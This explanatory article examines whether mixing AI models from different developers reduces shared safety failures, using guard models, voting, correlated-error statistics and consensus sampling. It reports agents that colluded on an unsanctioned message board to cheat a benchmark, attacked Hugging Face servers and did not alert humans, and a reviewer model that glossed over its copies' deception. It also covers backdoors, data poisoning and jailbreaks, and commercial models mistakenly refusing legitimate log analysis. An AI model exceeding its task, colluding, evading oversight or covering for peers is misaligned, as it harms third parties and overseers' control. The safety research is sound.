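# Combining different AI models for safety: whether mixed ensembles reduce shared failures

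## What a mixed-model safety system is, and why independence matters

A mixed ensemble, or heterogeneous ensemble, combines AI models that differ in family, size or training to produce one decision or output. Each model in the ensemble is called a member. A model family is a group of models with a common developer and line of descent, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Engineers mix models to save money or to get better answers. They also do it for safety, hoping that if one member misses a harmful request or a faulty piece of work, another will stop it.

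Most members are language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a text continues, and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. Developers then use safety training to steer the model away from harmful answers. According to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the usual methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization, which both adjust the model towards answers that people prefer. When the training works, the model refuses harmful requests. Covering a new kind of harm this way means retraining the model, which is expensive, so many developers add a guard model, a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe and leaves the main model unchanged.

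Any such checker can let through a harmful request, output or fault (a miss) or block a harmless request or output (a false refusal).

### How developers combine models

The simplest arrangement puts a guard model in front of the main model, behind it, or both. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes the basic version, in which the main model answers as usual if the guard labels the request safe, and otherwise the system returns a fixed refusal. A guard in front of the main model reads only the prompt, and when it blocks one, the system doesn't have to generate an answer. A guard behind the main model reads both the prompt and the response, and *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes that the extra context improves detection. The same guard model can pass a prompt at the front and flag it at the back because the response reveals the prompt's purpose.

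Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a service of this kind. Its AI Gateway sits between a customer's application and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others. Liao explains in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* that the gateway runs each prompt, and then each response, through Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta. The customer chooses which categories of hazard to watch for, and whether to block or only flag the messages in which the guard detects them. A blocked prompt never reaches the main model. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the guard does not look at images that a response links to, and responses from some types of model are not checked at all.

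In a second arrangement, one model reviews another's work. GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, includes a critic called the rubber duck. If a Claude model is writing the code, a GPT model can act as critic, and since May 2026 GitHub (2026) has also offered the reverse pairing. GitHub's stated reason in its announcement is that a model checking its own work brings "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic cannot change files, and the main agent decides what to do with the criticism. Unlike a guard, which can stop a request, the critic may therefore find a fault that still goes through. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a similar arrangement for research reports, in which GPT generates the report and Claude gives it a second pass.

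In voting, several members answer the same question and a decision rule, such as majority vote or "any member can block", combines their verdicts. The votes need not count equally. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026) compares a plain count with a scheme that weights each vote by the estimated reliability of the model that cast it. A joint failure occurs when two or more members fail on the same case. If they all give the same wrong answer, the failure is synchronized and looks like agreement from outside. On a question with many possible answers, members can all be wrong and still disagree, which warns the operator. A guard's verdict is only "safe" or "unsafe", so if every guard on a panel misses a harmful request, they all give the same wrong verdict.

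*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) sorts methods by when they combine models. A router acts before any model has answered, choosing one model and sending it the query. Nothing checks the answer unless the designer adds a guard. A router can still exploit differences between models if it sends each case to a model that handles it well. A cascade, a related method, tries models in sequence until one produces an acceptable answer, so a second model runs only if something has recognised the first answer as bad.

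### When a second checker adds protection

Take two guards and let either of them block. A harmful request now gets through only if both miss it. On requests that the first guard blocks anyway, the second contributes nothing, and on requests that both miss it contributes nothing either. All of its value lies in the cases that the first lets through and it does not. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put this as a formula: adding the second guard lowers the miss rate by

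$$p_1 \times \big(1 - P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed})\big),$$

where $p_1$ is the first guard's miss rate. If the first misses 10% of harmful requests and the second catches half of those, the pair misses 5%. The price is that the pair also blocks every harmless request that either guard would have blocked alone.

The formula does not include the second guard's overall miss rate, which is easy to overlook because developers usually publish overall rates. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) illustrates this with systems that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. One layer was a set of fixed text-matching rules. Adding rules for cloud computing cut that layer's own miss rate by a fifth. But when the improved layer was combined with any three of the four language models that Yang used as judges, the system caught exactly the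 same dangerous actions as before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules could catch.

A second copy of the same model adds little protection because the two tend to fail on the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) compares how pairs of AI agents fail to follow rules fixed in advance, and concludes that a second instance of the same model supplies almost no independent evidence. Using a different vendor's model weakened the link between the two agents' failures but did not eliminate it. Even in the most weakly linked pair, which used different vendors, the odds of one agent failing were about 18 times higher on tasks where the other had failed.

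### Independence and the joint miss rate

Two members are independent if one member's failure on a case doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. Their failure rates then multiply. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of harmful cases, 1% of harmful cases get past both, and adding a third independent checker with the same miss rate reduces this to 0.1%. This reduction is much of the appeal of stacking safeguards.

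To see when it holds, let $x$ stand for a harmful case, $b(x)$ for the chance that one checker misses it and $t(x)$ for the chance that the other does. These can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since a language model may give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. If the checkers run separately, the chance that both miss a particular case is $b(x)t(x)$. Averaging over all the cases that the system meets, which is what the symbol $E$ denotes, gives the joint miss rate:

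$$E[b(x)\,t(x)] = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t).$$

The first term on the right is the product of the two checkers' miss rates, which is how often both would miss if their failures were independent. The second is the covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for one checker tend to be hard for the other, zero when the difficulties are uncorrelated, and negative when cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

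The reasoning comes from the study of redundant software, where engineers run several separately written programs side by side so that one can cover for another. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled programs as random draws from all those a population of programmers might write. They defined each input's intensity as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. Two programs drawn from the same population have the same intensity function, so the covariance between their failures equals the variance of that function, which can never be negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur.

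Their illustration uses two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the throws were independent, both coins would land tails 25% of the time. The actual rate is 26%, the average of 16% and 36%, because both coins are always under the same condition, even though neither influences the other.

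A one-point gap grows quickly when difficulty varies more from input to input. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five of them under majority vote would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

In theory, building the programs by different methods can avoid this problem. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams write under deliberately different constraints, so that $b$ and $t$ become different functions and their covariance can be negative. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe the intuition as "what you find difficult, I may find easy". But they saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, and concluded that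 engineers have to measure the dependence between versions. Measurements in the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986 had already contradicted the assumption of independence. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated that experiment with AI coders in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*.

A convenient measure of independence is the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed joint miss rate divided by the product of the separate miss rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses it for a model that writes software and another that looks for the flaws, and it applies directly to two checkers. A ratio of 1 means the checkers fail independently. Above 1, they fail together more often than independent checkers would, and below 1, less often. Ghanem stresses that independence is a property of a pair of models on a given range of cases. A checker can be independent of one partner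 while its misses are strongly correlated with another's.

The ratio should be read alongside the separate miss rates, because they limit how high it can go. Two checkers cannot both miss more cases than the better one misses alone, so if each misses 10%, the ratio cannot exceed 10. When failures are rarer, it can be much higher. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a typical program fails on 0.58% of demands and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%, which is about 110 times the product of their separate failure rates.

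### A worked example: easy and hard cases

Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy to catch and 10% are hard, perhaps because the harmful purpose is well disguised. Each of two checkers misses 2% of the easy cases and 82% of the hard ones. Their verdicts on any single case are independent, and either checker can block it.

| Harmful cases | Share of all | One checker misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
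|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% | under 0.001% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67.2% | 55.1% |
| All together | 100% | 10% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| If independent overall | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

Each checker misses 10% of harmful cases overall, as in the simple multiplication, but the pair misses 6.8%, where independence predicts 1%. The coincident-failure ratio is about 6.8. The checkers often fail together because both are bad at hard cases. Only 10% of harmful cases are hard, but hard cases make up 82% of those the first checker misses, so the second checker is likely to miss them too.

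A third checker of the same kind lowers the all-wrong rate, the share of cases on which every member fails, only to 5.5%. It would take twelve such checkers to reach the 1% expected of two independent ones. Adding checkers helps even less if every checker is certain to miss some of the same cases. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed framework for layered safeguards, proves that adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of failures with such a common cause.

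Suppose instead that each checker has its own hard tenth of the harmful cases, with no overlap, and every other number stays the same. Each checker still misses 10% of harmful cases, but the pair misses only 0.36%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. A buyer who saw only the checkers' individual scores could not tell whether their hard cases overlapped.

How many cases get through also depends on the mix of cases. If an attacker works out which cases are hard for the original pair and sends only those, 67% will get through. A good coincident-failure ratio therefore does not make a system safe. The ratio on this traffic is exactly 1, because all the cases are equally hard and the checkers' remaining errors are independent.

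Yang's measurements show that the arithmetic is plausible. On 560 actions that the system should have blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions, about 4.7 times as many. The fixed rules, which don't use a language model, missed more on their own (13.4%) but were a much better partner for a judge. The rules and a judge both missed only 1.3%, slightly under the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. These figures count a referral to a human as a catch, and the test did not include attacks adapted to the system.

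People disagree about whether two language models from different companies can protect each other that well. Some argue that they can, because differences in data, design and training give them different weak points. Others argue that developers train the models on much the same text by much the same methods, so the models miss the same cases and their agreement proves little. A third view is that mixing models only replaces some failures with others, because a panel that misses less either refuses more harmless requests or fails in the routing, voting or exchanges between members, which a single model doesn't have.

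## The case that different models protect one another

Every copy of a model has the same faults, so a situation that brings out a fault in one copy can bring it out in all of them at once. For example, in an accident at OpenAI in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, took part in an attack that nobody had ordered.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents each had their own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. On July 8, an agent with an impossible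 task discovered that it could leave messages in a shared service that the sandboxes used to install software. Other agents found the messages and began to reply.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from that AI-evaluation group and one from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, mostly about ways to cheat on their tasks. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to try to learn how the benchmark's grading program worked. They ran code on the company's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

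About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. If each of 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been below 1 in 100,000. The agents instead shared a tendency to stay silent, and adding more of them did not correct it.

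The tendency to collaborate without permission probably came from training. OpenAI trained the research model while agents were already using an earlier unauthorised message board. The company later found that severe cases of such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Every copy of the model inherited the effects of that training. A model from another company would not have been through the same training, though its own might have gone wrong in other ways.

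The incident is weak evidence that mixing would have helped, because nobody ran a mixed population under the same conditions. The agents also read one another's messages, and OpenAI lists adopting goals from other agents among the causes, so communication may explain some of what looks like the effect of similarity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the same developer, joined too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite the incident as a case of near-identical agents failing together, but they add that counting providers or model families doesn't show whether a population will fail together. They borrow a distinction from ecology, where a system withstands a disturbance if the species that do the same job react to it differently.

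A second model that refuses different requests can make up for a mistaken refusal by the first. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the company first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which it ran on its own servers. The benefit depended on people knowing that the refusal was a mistake. An attacker could switch models in the same way to get around a correct refusal.

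The investigators had far more text than they could read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, including those of its own copies. METR reports that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's deceptive change to a private code repository was malicious. The investigators saw no outright lies, but could not rule them out. A model from another developer would not have been reviewing its own copies, but the investigators did not test whether one would have done better.

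### Flaws that one model has and another lacks

An attacker can also plant a flaw in a model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, added during training, that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing may never include that trigger.

Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and that backdoors in different models are independent. An operator who runs three copies of one model has a 1% chance that all three are compromised. With three different models, that chance falls to one in a million, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 3%. Mixing therefore helps if the decision rule prevents a single compromised model from doing harm. On a panel of guard models where any one can block, a backdoored guard that lets everything through does little damage while the others work. In a system that sends out one model's answer unchecked, mixing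 only makes it more likely that some answers come from a compromised model.

The assumption that different models fail independently needs checking, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and this could pass on a flaw. Cloud and colleagues tested this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trained on those numbers and sometimes developed the same obsession, although the numbers never mentioned cats.

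In that work, the trait passed through numbers mainly when the teacher and student shared a base model, the model from which a developer starts further training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this directly by training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had named it in none of 1,000 answers, so some of the trait did cross between model families. Each setting had only one training run, though smaller runs showed the same gap.

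This is probably because the numbers contain a statistical trace that depends on the teacher's internal workings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) represents each trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. Pushing a model along that direction makes it better at predicting text from a teacher with the trait. Across ten traits, a direction helped more reliably with text from the model that supplied it than with text from a different model.

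More worrying traits than a fondness for cats can spread this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a propensity to hack transferred, but that the effect depended on the exact set-up. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the basic result but reports almost no effect in one model, Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the phenomenon to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights.

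A different base model therefore gives partial protection, which may disappear when the training data is ordinary language. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which covert influence passed between model families through natural-language text. The riskiest combination is two guards that started from the same base model and learned from the same teacher's output, even if different companies sell them.

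### How two checkers can do better than independence

Two models with separate flaws can miss the same case less often than they would if their failures were independent; that is, the covariance between their misses can be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed this for redundant software built by deliberately different methods, an approach Ghanem calls forced diversity.

Take the two checkers whose hard cases do not overlap. Each misses 82% of its own hard tenth and 2% of everything else.

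| Harmful cases | Share of all | First misses | Second misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for the first only | 10% | 82% | 2% | 1.64% |
| Hard for the second only | 10% | 2% | 82% | 1.64% |
| Easy for both | 80% | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| All together | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0.36% |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives 0.164 + 0.164 + 0.032 = 0.36%. If the two checkers failed independently, the figure would be 10% of 10%, or 1%. The covariance is minus 0.64 percentage points because each checker is at its best whenever the other is at its worst.

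A small overlap in hard cases removes the mixed pair's advantage over independent checkers. Each percentage point of cases that are hard for both checkers adds 0.64 points to the joint miss rate. If a tenth of each checker's hard cases are also hard for the other, the pair misses exactly 1%, the same as independent checkers. If half are, it misses about 3.6%. Two copies of either checker would miss 6.8%, so the mixed pair is still much safer.

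This comparison with copies holds more generally. Write $b$ and $t$ for the two checkers' chances of missing a given case, as before. Since $(b-t)^2$ is never negative,

$$E[b\,t] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[b^2] + E[t^2]\big).$$

The left side is the joint miss rate of the mixed pair. The right side is the average of the joint miss rates for two copies of the first checker and two copies of the second. As long as the checkers run separately, the mixed pair can't do worse than that average, and it does better unless the two checkers are equally likely to miss each case. An operator who has two models and doesn't know which is better should therefore expect fewer joint misses from one of each than from two copies of a model picked at random. The argument holds even if the two models' failures are correlated and overlap heavily.

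An operator who knows which model is better may be safer running two copies of it than mixing models. If one checker misses 10% of every kind of case and the other misses 30%, a mixed pair misses 3%. Two copies of the better checker miss 1% and two copies of the worse one miss 9%, so the mixed pair beats their 5% average but misses three times as many cases as two copies of the better checker.

The result also does not imply that two commercial models will have complementary weaknesses. A software manager can order two teams to use different methods, but an engineer who wants the same effect from AI checkers has to choose or train the second one to catch what the first misses. Buying the second from another company does not ensure this, and Tieman and Markou note that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their separate error rates predict.

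### Consensus sampling

Adding a second checker doesn't help against harm that no checker can recognise. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image or plant a security hole in a long program, and some of this is provably undetectable from the output alone. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes an algorithm that uses several models to guard against such harm without any of them having to recognise it. The algorithm releases an output only if several models could plausibly have produced it.

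If two models working separately produce exactly the same output, there is good reason to trust it even if one of them is malicious, because the other produced it too. Two models almost never produce the same long output, so consensus sampling compares the probabilities they assign to an output instead. A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the model's probability for the whole text, even if another model wrote it. Consensus sampling requires drawing outputs from each model and obtaining each model's probability for any output, so a commercial service that returns only text does not provide enough access.

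The operator chooses three numbers: the number of models, $k$; the number of those it assumes are safe, $s$; and the maximum number of rounds, $R$. The operator doesn't need to know which models are safe. Each round has three steps.

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Obtain the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$, and sort these from smallest to largest, writing $p_{(1)}(y)$ for the smallest.
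3. Accept $y$ with probability

$$\frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)},$$

the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$.

If the algorithm accepts $y$, it returns $y$. Otherwise it starts another round, and after $R$ failed rounds it abstains, giving no answer.

With three models and $s=2$, the algorithm always accepts an output to which all three give the same probability. If a bad model gives some harmful output a probability of 0.3 and two good models each give it 0.0001, the average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.0001 and the average of all three is about 0.1. The algorithm therefore accepts this output about once in every thousand times that the bad model proposes it.

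Kalai and colleagues prove a limit on the risk. Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs, $q(U)$ the probability that the algorithm returns one of them, and $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$ the models' own probabilities of producing one, from smallest to largest. Then

$$q(U) \le R \times \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_s}{s}.$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. Nobody has to define $U$ in advance, because the bound holds for every possible set, including harms that nobody has thought of.

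The proof starts with a single round, where the chance of proposing $y$ is the average of all $k$ models' probabilities for $y$. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the $s$ smallest. A bad model can therefore raise the chance that a harmful output is proposed, but the acceptance probability falls to match. Since there are at most $R$ rounds, the chance of ever returning $y$ is at most $R$ times the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. Summing this over all outputs in $U$ gives the bound, because for each output the $s$ smallest probabilities sum to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of $s$ models, including the $s$ safest.

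In another example with three models, again with $s=2$ and $R=10$, the bad model produces something unsafe with probability 0.3, and each good model with probability 0.0001. The bound is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001. Picking one of the three models at random for each request would give a risk of about 0.1, a hundred times the bound. An operator who knew which models were good could use one of them alone and have a risk of 0.0001. The bound is ten times higher than that because the operator doesn't know which models are good.

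### When the models agree too little

The algorithm is useful only if the safe models tend to give probability to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure this overlap by taking, for each output, the smallest probability that any safe model gives it, and adding these up. The result is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never produce the same thing. If two safe models out of three have an overlap of 0.2, each round returns an answer with probability at least 0.1, and the chance of abstaining after $R$ rounds is at most $0.9^R$. More rounds mean fewer abstentions but a weaker bound on risk. With the good models' risk at 0.0001, as above:

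| Maximum rounds ($R$) | Unsafe output, at most | Abstention, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

Real models may overlap far less than this, because the overlap can shrink exponentially as outputs get longer. At an overlap of 0.001, guaranteeing an answer even half the time would take nearly 1,400 rounds. The bound on risk would then be about 0.14, worse than the 0.1 from picking a model at random. Short, constrained outputs are more promising. For a yes-or-no decision, overlap means how much the models agree, and two models may often give the same chemical formula or state the same fact.

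In the image experiment that accompanies the theory, Kalai and colleagues combined three sources for each of 30 prompts. One source hid a made-up credit card number in its images. The other two were safe, but they were the same image model, Janus-Pro-7B, so they overlapped completely. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released none in 30 trials, and by $R=4$ it no longer abstained. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as intended when the safe members are identical, but it provides little evidence about models from different developers.

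Consensus sampling therefore needs models with different flaws but similar good answers. Copies of one model overlap perfectly, but they all share any backdoor it has. If the models are very different, they are unlikely to have the same backdoor, but they may agree so rarely that the system hardly ever answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models for greater overlap, but leave most of that work to others. The algorithm also rejects an excellent answer if only one model could have produced it. They consider this unavoidable because that model might be the malicious one.

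If all the models are unsafe on a prompt, the algorithm provides no protection. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. With three models and $s=2$, an attacker would have to plant a backdoor with the same trigger in at least two of them. A jailbreak that works on many models requires no access to their training. If a jailbreak raises one good model's risk from 0.0001 to 0.3, the two safest models have an average risk of about 0.15. The theorem's bound is ten times that average, which is more than 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

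The bound also applies to only one prompt at a time. For hidden messages, the proof limits the leak to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits at $R=10$. Each credit card number in the image experiment took 67 bits, so a bad model would need at least 20 answers to leak one, and a system that handles thousands of requests would produce that many.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor to consensus sampling, called Reliable Consensus Sampling, that never abstains. One of its aims is to counter a bad model's ability to make consensus sampling abstain more often by lowering the probability it gives to a harmless output. This tactic can't push the risk above the theorem's bound, but it does block harmless outputs. For example, if three models all give a harmless output a probability of 0.01, consensus sampling always accepts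 it. If one of them is bad and lowers its figure to zero, the acceptance probability drops to 0.75.

The new algorithm runs the same $R$ rounds but keeps the rejected outputs and their acceptance probabilities. If every round fails, it makes a shortlist of up to $s$ outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these it adds up the largest probabilities that the models gave, using as many as there are models presumed unsafe, and it returns the output with the highest total. The bound on risk becomes

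$$q(U) \le R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\mu(U)$ is the average risk of the safe models, $Z$ the chance that a single round returns an answer, and $\rho(U)$ the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe.

The first term is the original guarantee. The second is the risk added by always answering, and it is largest when the safe models overlap little. With $Z=0.1$ and $R=10$, the fallback runs 35% of the time. If one in ten of those runs returned an unsafe output, that would add 0.035 to a bound that was previously 0.001. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible for large $R$, which is reasonable only if $Z$ is not tiny. A bad model can also exploit the way the fallback is chosen. With three models and $s=2$, it returns whichever shortlisted output has the highest probability from any single model, so a bad model can favour its own output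 by giving it a very high probability. In the paper's experiments, the new method was nevertheless more robust and more useful than the original, at a similar speed.

Another version learns from feedback. When an evaluator judges an answer unsafe, the system identifies the model that gave that answer the highest probability and leaves it out of later, similar tasks. This could remove a persistently bad member, but only if the evaluator can recognise the harm. A hidden message or a well-disguised security hole would get past the evaluator, and the model responsible would stay in the group.

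## The case that different models share their faults

Consensus sampling and the other arguments for mixing models work only if some members lack the flaw. Sceptics accept the arithmetic but expect the same flaws in every member, because companies build their models from similar material by similar methods. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that a system built on nominally different models can therefore still be a monoculture.

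### Where shared faults come from

Engineering standards have usually defined independence in terms of organisations. Ghanem points out that IEEE 1012, a verification standard, treats reviewers as independent if they are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model or train their own on the same public text. Ghanem therefore lists six things that two models can share to varying degrees.

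| What two models can share | Examples | Does a change of vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Overlapping public text, code and documentation | Usually not |
| Descent | The same base model, a common teacher, the same type of architecture | In part |
| Training procedure and vendor | The same safety-training data and the same tests | Yes |
| Tools and context | The same system prompt, search sources or scanners | No |
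| Method of checking | Both checkers are learned models, with no fixed rules or formal proofs | No |
| Standard of correctness | Both check against the same written specification | No |

Shared training data is probably the hardest source of common faults to avoid. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models. At least 62% had vulnerabilities, and the models made broadly the same coding errors, probably because they had learned from the same flawed public code. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from competing companies about the features of 300 writing systems. The models were strong on different scripts, but they overestimated and underestimated the same features by almost the same amounts. A second model might therefore fill gaps in the first one's knowledge without correcting a bias that both picked up from the same sources.

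Some shared errors have direct security consequences. Models writing code sometimes tell users to install a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. In tests of five leading models released between October 2025 and March 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 nonexistent package names that all five invented. If one of these models reviewed another's code, it might well accept one of these names. A program that checks the package registry would catch the name, at least until an attacker registers it.

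An attacker can also use shared data to compromise several models at once. The one-in-a-million chance that three different models all have a backdoor is correct only if backdoors occur independently. Ghanem cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can poison web-scale training data at modest cost. If three companies collect the same poisoned pages, their models' risks are no longer independent.

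Using models from different vendors removes only part of the risk that they inherit the same faults, because one company can build on another's downloadable weights or train on its model's answers. It helps most with faults that come from training and testing, which each company controls, but two companies may still use the same public safety data or tune their models to do well on the same tests.

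The last three rows of the table depend on how the operator builds the system. Two models from different vendors can both repeat a misleading search result if both read it. Yang's fixed rules complemented a language-model judge better than a second such judge did, which fits Ghanem's view that using a different method of checking helps more than using a different vendor. If the specification omits a hazard, every member of the ensemble can apply it correctly and still let the hazard through.

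### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors using two public leaderboards that record each model's answer to every question. The data included 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options from Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

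When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. Models picking at random among the wrong options would have matched 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than the random rate.

Some of the closest pairs were obviously related, such as two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both missed about 22% of all questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. An operator who paired them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

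Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic adds to a pair's match rate when the others stay the same. The figures below are in percentage points, and the accuracy rows are for a model one standard deviation above the average.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: different companies, average accuracy | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
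| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| One model more accurate than average | +1.3 to +1.4 | +5.4 to +5.5 |
| Extra if both are | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The Hugging Face starting point also assumes different architectures. On HELM, choosing two models from different companies instead of the same one lowers the expected match rate by only about 2 points. Replacing two average models with two that are each one standard deviation more accurate raises it by almost 14 points, to 74%. An operator who replaces two mediocre models from one company with two excellent ones from different companies should therefore expect a larger share of their joint errors to be identical, even though the new models will make fewer errors overall.

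Shared origin matters more on Hugging Face, where many entries are modified versions of other models. Sharing both company and architecture adds 14 points there, compared with 5 points when both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Models of similar size also matched more often. The regression did not include overlap in training data, which companies rarely disclose, so some of the apparent effect of accuracy could arise because accurate models trained on more of the same text.

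Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. For the 450 of the 1,800 combinations that also had human ratings, they calculated each model's error by subtracting the human rating from the model's. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and sharing a company made no statistically significant difference. Part of that correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If a person rated a résumé too harshly, every model that rated it fairly would appear to err in the same direction.

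The 42% and 60% figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they overstate how often a second model would fail to expose an error. Among questions that at least one of the two got wrong, an average pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time on each leaderboard, according to Kim and colleagues' appendix. Comparing the two answers would have revealed a disagreement on the other 76%, but not which model, if either, was right. For two HELM models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the 24% rises to about 32%.

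### Measuring similarity with CAPA

When two models are both accurate, how often they agree is a misleading measure of how similar they are. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, while two independent models that are each right half the time will both be right on only 25%. The accurate pair looks more alike, even though the models in both pairs are independent.

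Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

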